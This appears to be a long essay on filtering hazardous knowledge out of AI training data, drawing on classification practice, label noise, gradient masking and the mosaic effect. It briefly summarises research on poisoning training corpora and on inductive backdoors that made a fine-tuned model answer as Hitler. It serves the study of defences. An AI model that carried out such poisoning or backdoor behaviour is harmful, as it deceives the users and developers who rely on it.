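GAO's reviewers looked for errors in documents that officials had classified. Finding missed secrets requires rereading documents that officials have released. Under a 1998 law, the Energy Department reports to Congress on nuclear weapons information that other agencies have declassified by mistake. Its reviewers look for Restricted Data and for Formerly Restricted Data, which covers facts such as the size and location of the weapons stockpile and is still classified despite its name.

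The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) covers about four million pages that were open to the public at the National Archives. Reviewers found nuclear weapons information in 515 documents from the State Department and the Army. The department's *Thirteenth Report on Inadvertent Releases* (2003) gives a lower rate.

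| Report | Pages examined | Documents with nuclear weapons information | Documents per million pages | Improperly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | 1,266,000 | 109 | 86 | 103 (94%) |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 515 | 128 | 307 (60%) |

The department suggests that improper markings may have contributed to the releases, which is plausible because a reviewer skimming a box of files relies on the stamp at the top of the page. But in the 2007 report, the share of improperly marked documents varied widely between groups of files: 36 out of 36 in one State Department group, but only 20 out of 137 in one Army group. Altogether, 208 documents had proper markings and still reached the open shelves, so accurate labels are of little use if the person or program acting on them overlooks them.

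Neither report shows what share of the secrets the original reviewers caught, because neither counts the documents they correctly withheld. The two rates may differ only because the department examined different files. The 2003 report credits training with reducing errors and mentions a check of 45 newly declassified collections, 40 of which contained no mistakes. Those collections may also have held fewer nuclear documents to miss.

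To find a filter's misses, a developer has to do the same tedious work on the text the filter kept. Anthropic's staff read samples of the documents their filter had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. Random sampling is inefficient when misses are rare. At the rate in the 2007 report, someone reading 10,000 pages would expect to find about one missed document.

### A million diplomatic cables

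Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, asked whether officials classify consistently enough for a program to predict their decisions. They used nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 (messages between Washington and its embassies). Each was originally marked Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. If officials had marked cables at random, no program could have predicted the markings.

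The group gave its program only information that was available before a cable was sent: the words of the message, the sender and recipient, the subject line, the responsible office, and two sets of standard keywords. The group tried twelve learning algorithms and combined the best seven in a weighted vote. It divided the cables into three parts and tested the program on cables it had not learned from.

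The program found 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives, which by the paper's definitions appears to be a share of the cables it flagged. That share would be far higher in a web archive, where weapons text is much rarer than secrets are in a diplomatic archive. The words of the message were the most useful single feature. Using only the sender and recipient, the program found 95 percent of the restricted cables, but a third of the cables it flagged this way were false positives. Web pages have no comparably reliable record of who wrote to whom.

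Limited Official Use caused the most trouble. The executive order of the time defined Secret and Confidential by the damage that disclosure could cause, but Limited Official Use had no such definition. The program performed notably better when Souza and colleagues left those cables out. They could not reliably distinguish them with any combination of features and algorithms, and doubt any other method would. The likely reason is that officials had no common idea of what the label meant. Asking a filter's labellers to flag "concerning" biology would risk the same result.

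The group then read cables on which the program and the official marking disagreed. Among the cables marked unclassified that the program rated most likely to be classified, hundreds were mislabeled in the database. One concerned Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of a nuclear facility, and its text showed that it had been Confidential. In other cases, the State Department received a cable as Secret and forwarded it to another post as unclassified. Some cables had been unclassified from the start although they contained material that experts with clearances considered highly sensitive, such as a confidential informant's account of a kidnapping in Cyprus.

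These cases suggest that staff can check a filter's labels more efficiently by starting with the documents labelled harmless that the text classifier scores as most likely to be hazardous, rather than reading documents at random. However, this method finds only errors that the classifier can recognise. It would miss a cable whose sensitivity depends on facts outside the text, such as the paper's example of a routine travel booking for someone on a secret mission.

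The data also had gaps that probably matter. The government still withheld the text of 410,539 cables, and the text of another 128,026 was lost, some of it through deliberate deletion. Secret cables were more than three times as likely as unclassified or Limited Official Use ones to be missing from the database. The program therefore learned from secrets that had survived and that the government was willing to release. Similarly, when developers train text classifiers on proxy knowledge or invented examples, the training data lacks the most dangerous material.

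### A program that learned from declassification reviewers

In 2016, Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on how much officials agree about what should be classified, but they considered the review of Hillary Clinton's e-mails an accidental experiment. Reviewers decided that 6.9 percent of the messages contained classified information that Clinton and her aides had not treated as classified. This comparison left out everything the aides had correctly protected or needlessly classified, so it could not measure their accuracy. Souza and colleagues called for double-blind tests, in which officials would judge the same documents without knowing each other's answers.

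The State Department's work on automating declassification reviews has since produced some figures on agreement. Between October 2022 and January 2023, its data scientists trained a program on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. The program can recommend release or continued secrecy, or leave the decision to a person. Officials put its agreement with the reviewers at about 96 percent in Government Executive (2023) and over 97 percent in FedScoop. Federal News Network reported that one official attributed some of the remaining disagreements to faulty data.

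These figures are less impressive than they look, because the department releases nearly everything. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the department declassified 98 percent of its cables from 1998. Reviewers decided on a fifth of them, and the department accepted the program's recommendations for the rest. A program that released every cable would have matched the final outcome 98 percent of the time. Two people who each withheld 2 percent of the cables at random would agree on about 96 percent.

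Separate accuracy figures for release and secrecy decisions are more useful than a combined figure. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's reviews, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that the program was right 99.29 percent of the time when it recommended release and 81.43 percent when it recommended secrecy. The department accepted the lower figure because people check every recommendation to withhold. The program initially left 47,218 of the 121,536 cables from 1998 undecided. Charlston described similar cases from 1997 as ambiguous and said even experts "may reach conflicting results" on them.

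After a first check by reviewers, the data scientists retrained the program and had reviewers check it again. The reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of the recommendations to release in their sample, but with only 58.1 percent of the 405 recommendations to withhold, where the data scientists had expected 85 percent. Stehle and colleagues traced the shortfall to a misreading of the declassification guidance, and the department resolved it by explaining the policy to the reviewers again. The problem was not visible in the overall agreement rate, which was still about 99 percent because the program recommended release far more often than withholding.

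Reviewers in these checks were confirming decisions that the program had already made, so the checks were not the blind test that Souza and colleagues wanted. They did show that a program can expose inconsistency among the people who supervise it. By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80 percent, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department kept reviewers for uncertain cables and quality checks, partly to catch new topics that the program had not learned about.

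In June 2026 the department also reduced the number of judgements other agencies have to make. Powers (2026), in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, tells agencies they no longer need to send the department most of its older information for review before release. The exceptions include confidential sources and candid remarks by foreign officials that have "long term sensitivity", which agencies still have to judge. The memorandum is also inconsistent about the date limit. It applies the waiver to information dated "2006 and earlier" in one sentence and to records created "prior to 2006" in another, so two careful officials could treat a record from March 2006 differently.

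Other agencies are adopting AI tools to redact records that the public requests, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). If an agency judges such a tool by how well it matches past redactions, the tool will score well for repeating past mistakes.

### Scoring a program against fallible reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent). Their agreement rate is therefore 68 percent, lower than the 80 percent accuracy of each reviewer.

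The same reasoning applies to a program. If the program is right with probability *p* and the reviewer who supplies the labels is right with probability *r*, the program's measured score is

*m* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

| True accuracy of the program | Score if reviewers are right 80% of the time | Score if reviewers are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% |
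| 100% | 80% | 95% |

A perfect program scores only 80 percent when measured against the less accurate reviewers' labels. A program that is right 90 percent of the time scores 74 percent, and a developer who sees that score might spend months looking for faults in the program.

The experiment that Souza and colleagues called for, a test of how often people agree, would help the developer correct the score. If two equally accurate reviewers agree on a share *A* of the documents, each is right with probability *r* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)), assuming they do better than chance. The developer can then solve the first equation for *p*.

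The correction works only if mistakes are independent and equally likely for both answers. Reviewers who misread the same guide make the same mistakes, so they agree more often without being more accurate. If they all mislabel the same 20 percent of documents, a program that learns to copy them exactly will score 100 percent against their labels but be right only 80 percent of the time.

Adding more reviewers has the same limitation. If reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote of three is right about 90 percent of the time, and a vote of five about 94 percent. But voting doesn't correct a misreading that the reviewers share.

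Labelling errors distort a test even more when the target is rare. If 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous and labellers get 1 percent of each kind wrong, they will correctly label 990 documents as hazardous and wrongly label 9,990 harmless ones as hazardous too. A perfect text classifier would then appear to miss 91 percent of the hazardous documents. A test set with a larger share of hazardous text reduces this distortion but understates false alarms.

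Souza and colleagues write that a program "cannot be more accurate than the intrinsic consistency of the data allows". This is too strong if it refers to the program's true accuracy. Random errors don't consistently favor one label, so a program with enough examples can learn the underlying rule despite them. Their own program did this when it gave high scores to secret cables that the database listed as unclassified. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a program learns them as part of the rule.

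### Filtering with deliberately wrong labels

Rathi and Radford measured what label noise does to a filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the experiment that removed medical knowledge. They first needed labels for single tokens, which are hard to get from people. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal signals into thousands of features, and chose 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens where the features were less active. They expected mistakes in these labels and hoped the text classifier would learn the general pattern without copying them. Their best classifier agreed with the labels 89 percent of the time.

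Researchers simulated a worse classifier by randomly reversing some of its decisions, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If the classifier's original accuracy is *a* and the share of reversed decisions is *f*, the new error rate is 1 − *a*(1 − *f*) − *f*(1 − *a*). Reversing 10 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. Even a small increase made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but further increases made less difference at high error rates, presumably because the filter was already having little effect.

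The last few points of accuracy therefore seem to matter a great deal, but they are also the hardest to measure when labellers disagree. The 11 percent error rate was measured against imperfect labels, so the true rate may be higher or lower.

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers its threshold and trains a model large enough to learn other subjects from the remaining text. This may be true, but they tested it by lowering the threshold of their best classifier. A poor classifier might give low scores to hazardous passages it can't interpret, and a threshold low enough to remove them would also remove much harmless text.

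In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents as medical or not, and every token took the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, though the gap widened in larger models. This should help developers, because labelling a sentence takes much less work than labelling every word in it.

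In another experiment, a small, weak model supplied the labels and a larger one learned from them. The larger model became more accurate than its teacher at classifying tokens, but was consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be because each document contains hundreds of tokens, so a token classifier has many more examples to average out the labeling mistakes. The result is a warning for developers who filter whole documents, as EleutherAI did.

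Randomly flipped labels are probably a mild form of label noise, because they scatter the missed tokens across all of medicine. A labeller who misunderstands one branch of virology may let through nearly all the text on it. The model would then train on a coherent body of text about that branch, and the average error rate would barely reflect the mistake.

### Steering missed text into removable weights

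A model learns from any hazardous document that the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a variant of an earlier method called gradient routing, which is meant to limit what the model keeps from such documents. The developer reserves a small part of the model for hazardous knowledge, tries to concentrate that knowledge there during training, and then deletes that part.

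Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and units that process each token further. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in every layer. Training then depends on the label:

- For text labelled as belonging to the forget domain, the whole model makes its predictions, but only the reserved weights change. The training algorithm calculates an adjustment, called a gradient, for every weight and then sets those outside the reserved part to zero.
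- For text that is confidently labelled harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For everything else, including forget-domain text that the labels missed, training proceeds as usual and any weight can change.

At the end, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

Labelled examples are meant to establish the hazardous subject in the reserved weights. The model should then use those weights for similar unlabelled text, so that training adjusts them most, though nothing in the procedure forces this. The group measured the adjustments and found that forget-domain text, even without a label, changed the reserved weights much more than harmless text did. In the rest of the model, the two kinds of text caused changes of similar size, so the group thinks the size of the adjustments does not fully explain why the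 method works.

The clearest test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be deleted. The group deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With 20 percent unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many. With a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The test was easy, however, because Spanish and English use mostly different words, while hazardous biology shares its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

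A harder test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain and labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain more biology. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text as well as each of these models does. A high figure for biology means that the removal worked, while a high figure for other subjects is an unwanted side effect.

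| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered data trained on general text for more of those steps.

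Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off than either filter, since it removes more biology at any given level of performance on other subjects. But that comparison includes filtered models from partway through training. Among the finished models, the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Some developers might still prefer masking for weapons knowledge, if removing the last few percent of biology matters a great deal to them.

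Masking was also no harder to undo than strict filtering. The group retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens after either masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after the unlearning method RMU.

Masking helps mainly when the labels miss hazardous text. In further tests with the Spanish stories, its advantage was especially large when the labels caught between 40 and 80 percent of the forget domain, and it disappeared when they caught everything. Masking offers much less protection against false alarms. A harmless article labeled hazardous trains only the reserved weights, so when the developer deletes those weights, the model loses most of what it learned from the article. Masking also can't clarify a vague category. The group gave each Wikipedia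 article only its highest-scoring topic, so an article on an infection counted as either biology or medicine, even if it was about both.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models make missed documents more or less dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a training corpus. The number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which suggests that filters for larger models would need to miss a smaller share of the corpus. But attackers write these documents to influence the model, so ordinary missed pages may matter less. With selective gradient masking, the share of missed Spanish text that the model effectively learned from fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but even the largest of those models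 was about a hundredth the size of the ones EleutherAI used to test filtering.

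## Harmless pieces that add up: the mosaic effect

A filter that labels every document correctly can still fail if the documents it keeps let a model work out what the removed ones contained. This is the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless items reveal something sensitive when combined. American officials and judges have argued about it since the 1950s, mainly over whether the government may withhold the harmless items too. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the effect uncontroversial as a fact about the world but notes that people usually invoke it as an argument.

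### Links, inferences and syntheses

The term covers three processes, which demand different amounts of work from whoever combines the items.

A compilation can reveal a link between separate pieces of information. Suppose one public list names the universities that took part in a secret project, and another names the specialists at each university. Anyone who compares the lists can make a good guess at who did the research, even if they don't understand the science.

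People can infer a secret from material that never states it. In 1940 and 1941, American journals printed so few articles on the atomic nucleus that a Soviet expert concluded the United States had made the subject secret, according to Quist's history of atomic secrecy, which FAS hosts. Quist also describes a clue that was published despite the physicists' self-censorship. In 1940 a Princeton physicist withheld a paper on the element now called plutonium. Shortly afterwards, a journal published a Berkeley report on a neighbouring element that hinted at the possibility raised in the withheld paper, and Britain protested through its embassy.

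Synthesizing published facts takes enough expertise to know which few of many thousands matter, notice which are wrong, and supply the missing steps between them.

A model trains on every document the filter keeps, so spreading the parts of a secret across different sources does not protect it. Experiments are needed to determine how well models can combine those parts and draw inferences from them.

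### The American rule on compilations

Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that no item reveals on its own. The Federation of American Scientists quotes this rule from a 2003 executive order, and *§ 1203.302*, a NASA regulation, restates it. In 2008 the Navy told its officials to consider the rule whenever they updated a classification guide, because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation warned that the rule is open to misuse because it depends even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

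Quist thinks officials should hardly ever need to classify a collection of unclassified pieces. His chapter on the *Classification of Compilations of Information* starts from what some call the keystone principle, found in several Energy Department guides, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece has to stay secret. Under this principle, a collection of harmless pieces cannot reveal a secret. If a collection of released pieces does reveal one, an official has wrongly released a piece, and Quist would correct the guide that allowed the release. Classifying the collection would achieve little, because an adversary can gather the pieces independently.

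The principle does not cover a compiler who adds expertise, for instance by picking out the reliable figures from many unreliable ones. Quist treats that selection as new information, which officials can judge like any other information.

Quist also argues from arithmetic. If each Confidential item has a damage of 1, each Secret item 100 and each unclassified item 0, then any number of unclassified items has a total damage of 0. This argument is weak because it works only if the damage from one item does not depend on the others, and in the mosaic effect, items that are harmless alone can do damage when combined. The keystone principle is a better basis for Quist's position.

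On this scale, a hundred different Confidential items would do as much damage as one Secret item, so together they should be classified Secret. But an employee cleared only for Confidential material could then acquire Secret information by reading two Confidential reports, one with 60 items and the other with 50. Quist concludes that the rule is sound in theory but may be unworkable.

Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. That doesn't settle whether the locations of 23 silos, or 499, are classified. Real guides on communications security had the same problem. They classified any "substantially complete" inventory without specifying how much of an inventory that was, so an official who settled on 90 percent was making a new classification decision without the authority to do so. A text classifier that scores documents separately couldn't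 apply even a clear threshold, because it processes one silo at a time and has no record of how many it has already let through.

In a case much like this puzzle, decided in 1982, a reporter had asked the Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, noting that different people could request them one at a time. The appeals court sided with the Army. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make each unit's rating Confidential, which is the remedy Quist recommends.

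Quist's remedy requires officials to foresee what a reader could infer. They must assume that anyone who obtains the information is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related information the government has already released. Few people have ever fit that description, but a model trained on a large web archive comes closer, at least in the amount of text it has processed.

### What the courts accepted

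Judges have mostly let agencies decide what could be part of a mosaic. The passage they quote most comes from a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. The plaintiffs alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their messages abroad, which the government refused to confirm or deny. They argued that a yes or no would not reveal which communication circuits the agency monitored or how.

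Writing for a federal appeals court in *Halkin v. Helms*, Robb (1978) called that argument naive. A foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the agency monitored by comparing the plaintiffs whose messages were intercepted with those whose messages were not. Intelligence work, he wrote, was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a spy story. The court gave the executive "utmost deference", upholding the dismissal of the claims about one interception programme and allowing the government to stay silent about another. The trial judge had heard some of the government's evidence in private, without the plaintiffs' lawyers.

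The Supreme Court considered a simpler inference in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), where the requesters wanted to know who had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of research into brainwashing and behaviour control. The Court held that the agency could withhold the researchers' names. It could also withhold the names of their institutions, because someone familiar with the project could often use them to identify the researchers. The CIA had already named the institutions that did not object, but the Court did not think this obliged it to name the rest.

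The Court deferred to the director of the CIA because the director, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture," and because a foreign agency might learn something even from an explanation of why a detail had to stay secret. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined an intelligence source far too broadly.

Courts still accept the argument. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a trial judge's view that some CIA information was too old to remain classified, and compared each minor detail to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *ACLU v. CIA* (2022).

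### An argument that is hard to disprove

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published a paper that its abstract describes as the first detailed study of the mosaic theory, according to Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. Pozen accepts that harmless items can combine into something important, but he objected that year in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that the argument has no natural limit. Any item might become dangerous when combined with some other item, so the reasoning applies to nearly everything a government holds. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because when an agency says that an unknown adversary might combine an item with unknown facts to cause harm, a critic cannot show that no such combination exists. An agency with a poor case for secrecy therefore has good reason to use the argument.

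Pozen's most serious example is *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the September 2001 attacks, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public, arguing that scraps of testimony could help terrorists. The court accepted this argument for every hearing in the class without asking what a particular hearing might reveal. It said it could not see the mosaic, and Pozen found this a strange reason to approve the closure.

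When Pozen wrote, he knew of only one Freedom of Information Act case in which a court had rejected the mosaic argument. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on a type of search warrant that lets the FBI delay telling the target. The government replied that criminals could adapt if they learned how often agents used these warrants. The judge examined that claim, found it too weak and ordered the statistics released. As Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national security cases, so its record in mosaic cases is not strong evidence that the argument itself persuades judges.

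The government's best reply is that its own experts are most likely to recognise a dangerous combination, and that describing it in open court would reveal it to adversaries. Some evidence also suggests that people can work out secrets from released files. Around 1980 the FBI ran a test called Operation Mosaic on documents it had already released. According to the records request in MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, the test's conclusion was that seemingly innocuous information could be combined to reveal an informant's identity or details of an investigation. Judge Williams later noted that William Webster, the FBI's director, had described the test in a 1982 article.

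Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence without knowing how many documents the testers read, how often they succeeded, and how often they named the wrong person. Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) summarises a lawsuit over the FBI's records on mosaic theory. The appeals court found that the FBI had not properly explained why it treated some files as irrelevant, or how it knew that others had been destroyed.

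Old case notes from the Justice Department contain a better example. An appeals court refused to release documents about a small number of incidents, even with the names removed, because the requester and others who knew about the incidents could still identify the informant. The court could say what the secret was, who would combine the items and what those people already knew. A judge can ask for these three things without claiming to understand intelligence better than the CIA.

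The same questions are useful inside an AI company. An employee who wants to remove general microbiology because it "might help someone" is making the argument that Pozen criticises, and colleagues will find it just as hard to refute. Unlike courts, developers can test this argument by training a model without the disputed documents and seeing whether it loses the dangerous ability.

### Bomb designs from public sources

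Three episodes from the history of nuclear weapons tested how far people could get by synthesis.

The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment between 1964 and 1967 to learn how easily one more country might design a nuclear bomb. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, gave them no access to secret information, and asked them for a credible design. When the physicists needed an experimental result, they described the experiment on paper and specialists worked out what would have happened. The project took about three person-years. A heavily censored summary indicates that the laboratory's experts judged the design credible.

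Three person-years is well below the Smyth Report's limit of a year's work for 15 scientists. By that standard, secrecy about the basic design was no longer worth much. But the physicists could learn from the specialists' answers when an idea was failing, and a foreign team would not have had that help. They also only had to produce a design on paper, not obtain the material for a weapon or build one.

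In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear bomb on paper using only public information. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips, by his own account a below-average physics student, concluded that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". He wanted to persuade the government to guard plutonium better, not to restrict what students could read. His design is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment because nobody has published an expert test of whether it would have worked.

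In the third episode, which went to court, the journalist Howard Morland spent months interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees for an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*. When the department sued in 1979 to stop publication, it accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The court temporarily blocked the article. Under the born-secret doctrine, it did not matter that Morland had never held a clearance.

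The government's phrase describes a synthesis of public ideas, which Morland had selected and connected in a way that was not widely known. Quist's rule would therefore count the article as a compilation with expertise added. Yet the government gave up trying to suppress it when others published much the same information. If several people can independently make a synthesis from public material, suppressing one version delays the next reader by the time it takes to repeat the work.

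The Livermore physicists and Morland both had knowledgeable people to consult, and a language model can now give that kind of help. A model can also read far more than Morland could in a few months. But none of these episodes shows what a model can put together from its training data alone.

### Paris from a list of distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues were the first to show that a model can infer an unstated fact from evidence scattered across its training documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out of context" because the model sees the evidence only during training, not when it answers.

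In the test, researchers choose a hidden fact *z*, write many training documents *D* that depend on *z* without stating it, and fine-tune the model on them. They then ask questions *Q* whose answers also depend on *z* but that look nothing like the documents. If the model beats a suitable baseline on *Q*, it must have learned *z* from *D*.

| Task | What the training documents contained | What the model had to infer |
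|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a numbered city and known cities | Which city it was |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | Whether each coin was biased, and how much |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of an unnamed rule | The rule, such as "divide by 3 and round down" |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from one of two rules, with no label | Both rules |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value |

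In the best-known task, the model learned to predict the distance between "City 50337" and places such as Sydney. The group left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of it and added noise to the distances so that no document could reveal the answer. The fine-tuned model could then identify the city as Paris, name its country and answer a question about its food, all without writing out any reasoning. The group trained ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each on about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities.

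To rule out lucky guesses, the group usually set a baseline by asking the same question about the other hidden names and counting how often the model gave this answer. Models beat their baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the group compared them. GPT-3.5 did worse when the group put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, and it failed entirely on the cities, coins and parity tasks. The group had not tried to make the prompts work well, but the result suggests that the models learned the hidden facts during training rather than deducing them when asked.

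The ability was also unreliable. The models never learned some of the functions, and smaller models did poorly on complicated structures. On the distance task, the average error was 283 kilometres for faraway cities and larger for nearby ones, which were absent from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether the effect matters in practice for models of that time.

A larger difference between these tasks and a filtered corpus is that GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, including its location, and only had to link a new name to it. If a filter has removed a weapons method from the training data, the model has no stored method to link to and would have to construct it. The functions task is closer to that, but most of its rules were short and familiar. Every training document also bore directly on the hidden fact, whereas the hints in a web archive would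 lie among millions of irrelevant pages.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born, and asked questions that required combining them. When the two facts had appeared only in separate documents, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they succeeded if they could write out their reasoning. Since models now routinely reason at length before answering, this failure offers little protection.

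Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a true mosaic in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a taste for Wagner. None of the details identified anyone on its own, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to answer as Hitler. A reviewer reading the details one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them. Here too, though, the model was identifying someone it had read about in pretraining.

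The most relevant evidence on hazardous subjects comes from Maiwald and colleagues, whose filtered protein model partially recovered after further training on non-viral proteins alone. The recovery did not require any excluded protein to slip through the filter, because viral and non-viral proteins follow many of the same physical rules.

### Recovering what nobody had published

A model can also make inferences while in use, by reasoning and running programs. Anthropic described an example in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* in October 2026. Some widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects and signs data, depend on "seed" numbers. The NSA supplied these without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An internal Claude model worked out where the seeds came from in under half an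 hour.

An ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a clock, had produced the seeds. Human searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Claude therefore recovered a fact that its owner had never disclosed, even though the best-known clue was wrong. The answer was reassuring because it makes a deliberate weakness much less likely.

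The case was unusually favourable to the model because the seeds were public. Anyone with a theory of how the NSA made them could run the procedure on a computer and see very quickly whether it produced the same numbers. Someone guessing at a missing step in a biological method has to test the guess in a laboratory, and a failure may not show which step was wrong.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. No existing document described these attacks, so filtering the training data for such descriptions would not have prevented their discovery. In subjects where a model can easily check its own ideas,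 it may be able to find new dangers even if the known ones are filtered out of its training data.

### Why nobody can check every combination

The obvious remedy is to test combinations of documents as well as single ones. The number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n* is

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!),

which grows very quickly with *k*. A collection of only 1,000 documents gives the following totals:

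| Documents per combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | about 41 billion |
| 5 | about 8 trillion |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10²³ |

The web corpus that EleutherAI filtered held roughly 400 million documents, which form about 80 quadrillion pairs. A program that checked a million pairs a second would take about 2,500 years to check them all.

Checking pairs of documents would not be enough anyway. A hidden city's exact distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, and the two usually cross at two points. Only a third distance shows which point is right. If the hidden city were Paris, a program that checked every pair of documents would find none that identified it, and would approve the whole set.

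False alarms would make the results useless even with unlimited computing power. Among 1,000 documents, each belongs to 498,501 triples. If the program wrongly flagged one triple in 10,000, an average document would be part of about 50 flagged triples, and the developer would have grounds to remove every document.

A more practical method is to start from the secret and look for documents that point towards it, much as Quist would look for the piece that an official wrongly released. This avoids searching all combinations, but it works only for a danger that someone has already identified. It also becomes laborious when the hints are redundant. Suppose *n* documents hint at a fact and any *k* of them are enough to infer it. The filter then has to remove *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent the inference. If there are 30 hints and any three will do, removing 27 still leaves enough, so the developer has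 to find at least 28. The keystone principle works well for a jigsaw puzzle because each piece exists once, but published science repeats the same information, so there may be no single document whose removal prevents the inference.

### Wider filters, model tests and guarded materials

A developer can widen the filter to remove the neighbouring subjects that the hints come from. Like closing all the deportation hearings, this withholds a great deal of harmless knowledge, and it may not work well. When Shilov and colleagues widened their biology filter to neighbouring subjects, it removed hardly any more biology knowledge and did far more damage to those subjects. They measured only how well a model predicts encyclopedia text, so a wider filter might do more against a particular dangerous inference. A developer should have evidence that it does before removing so much harmless knowledge.

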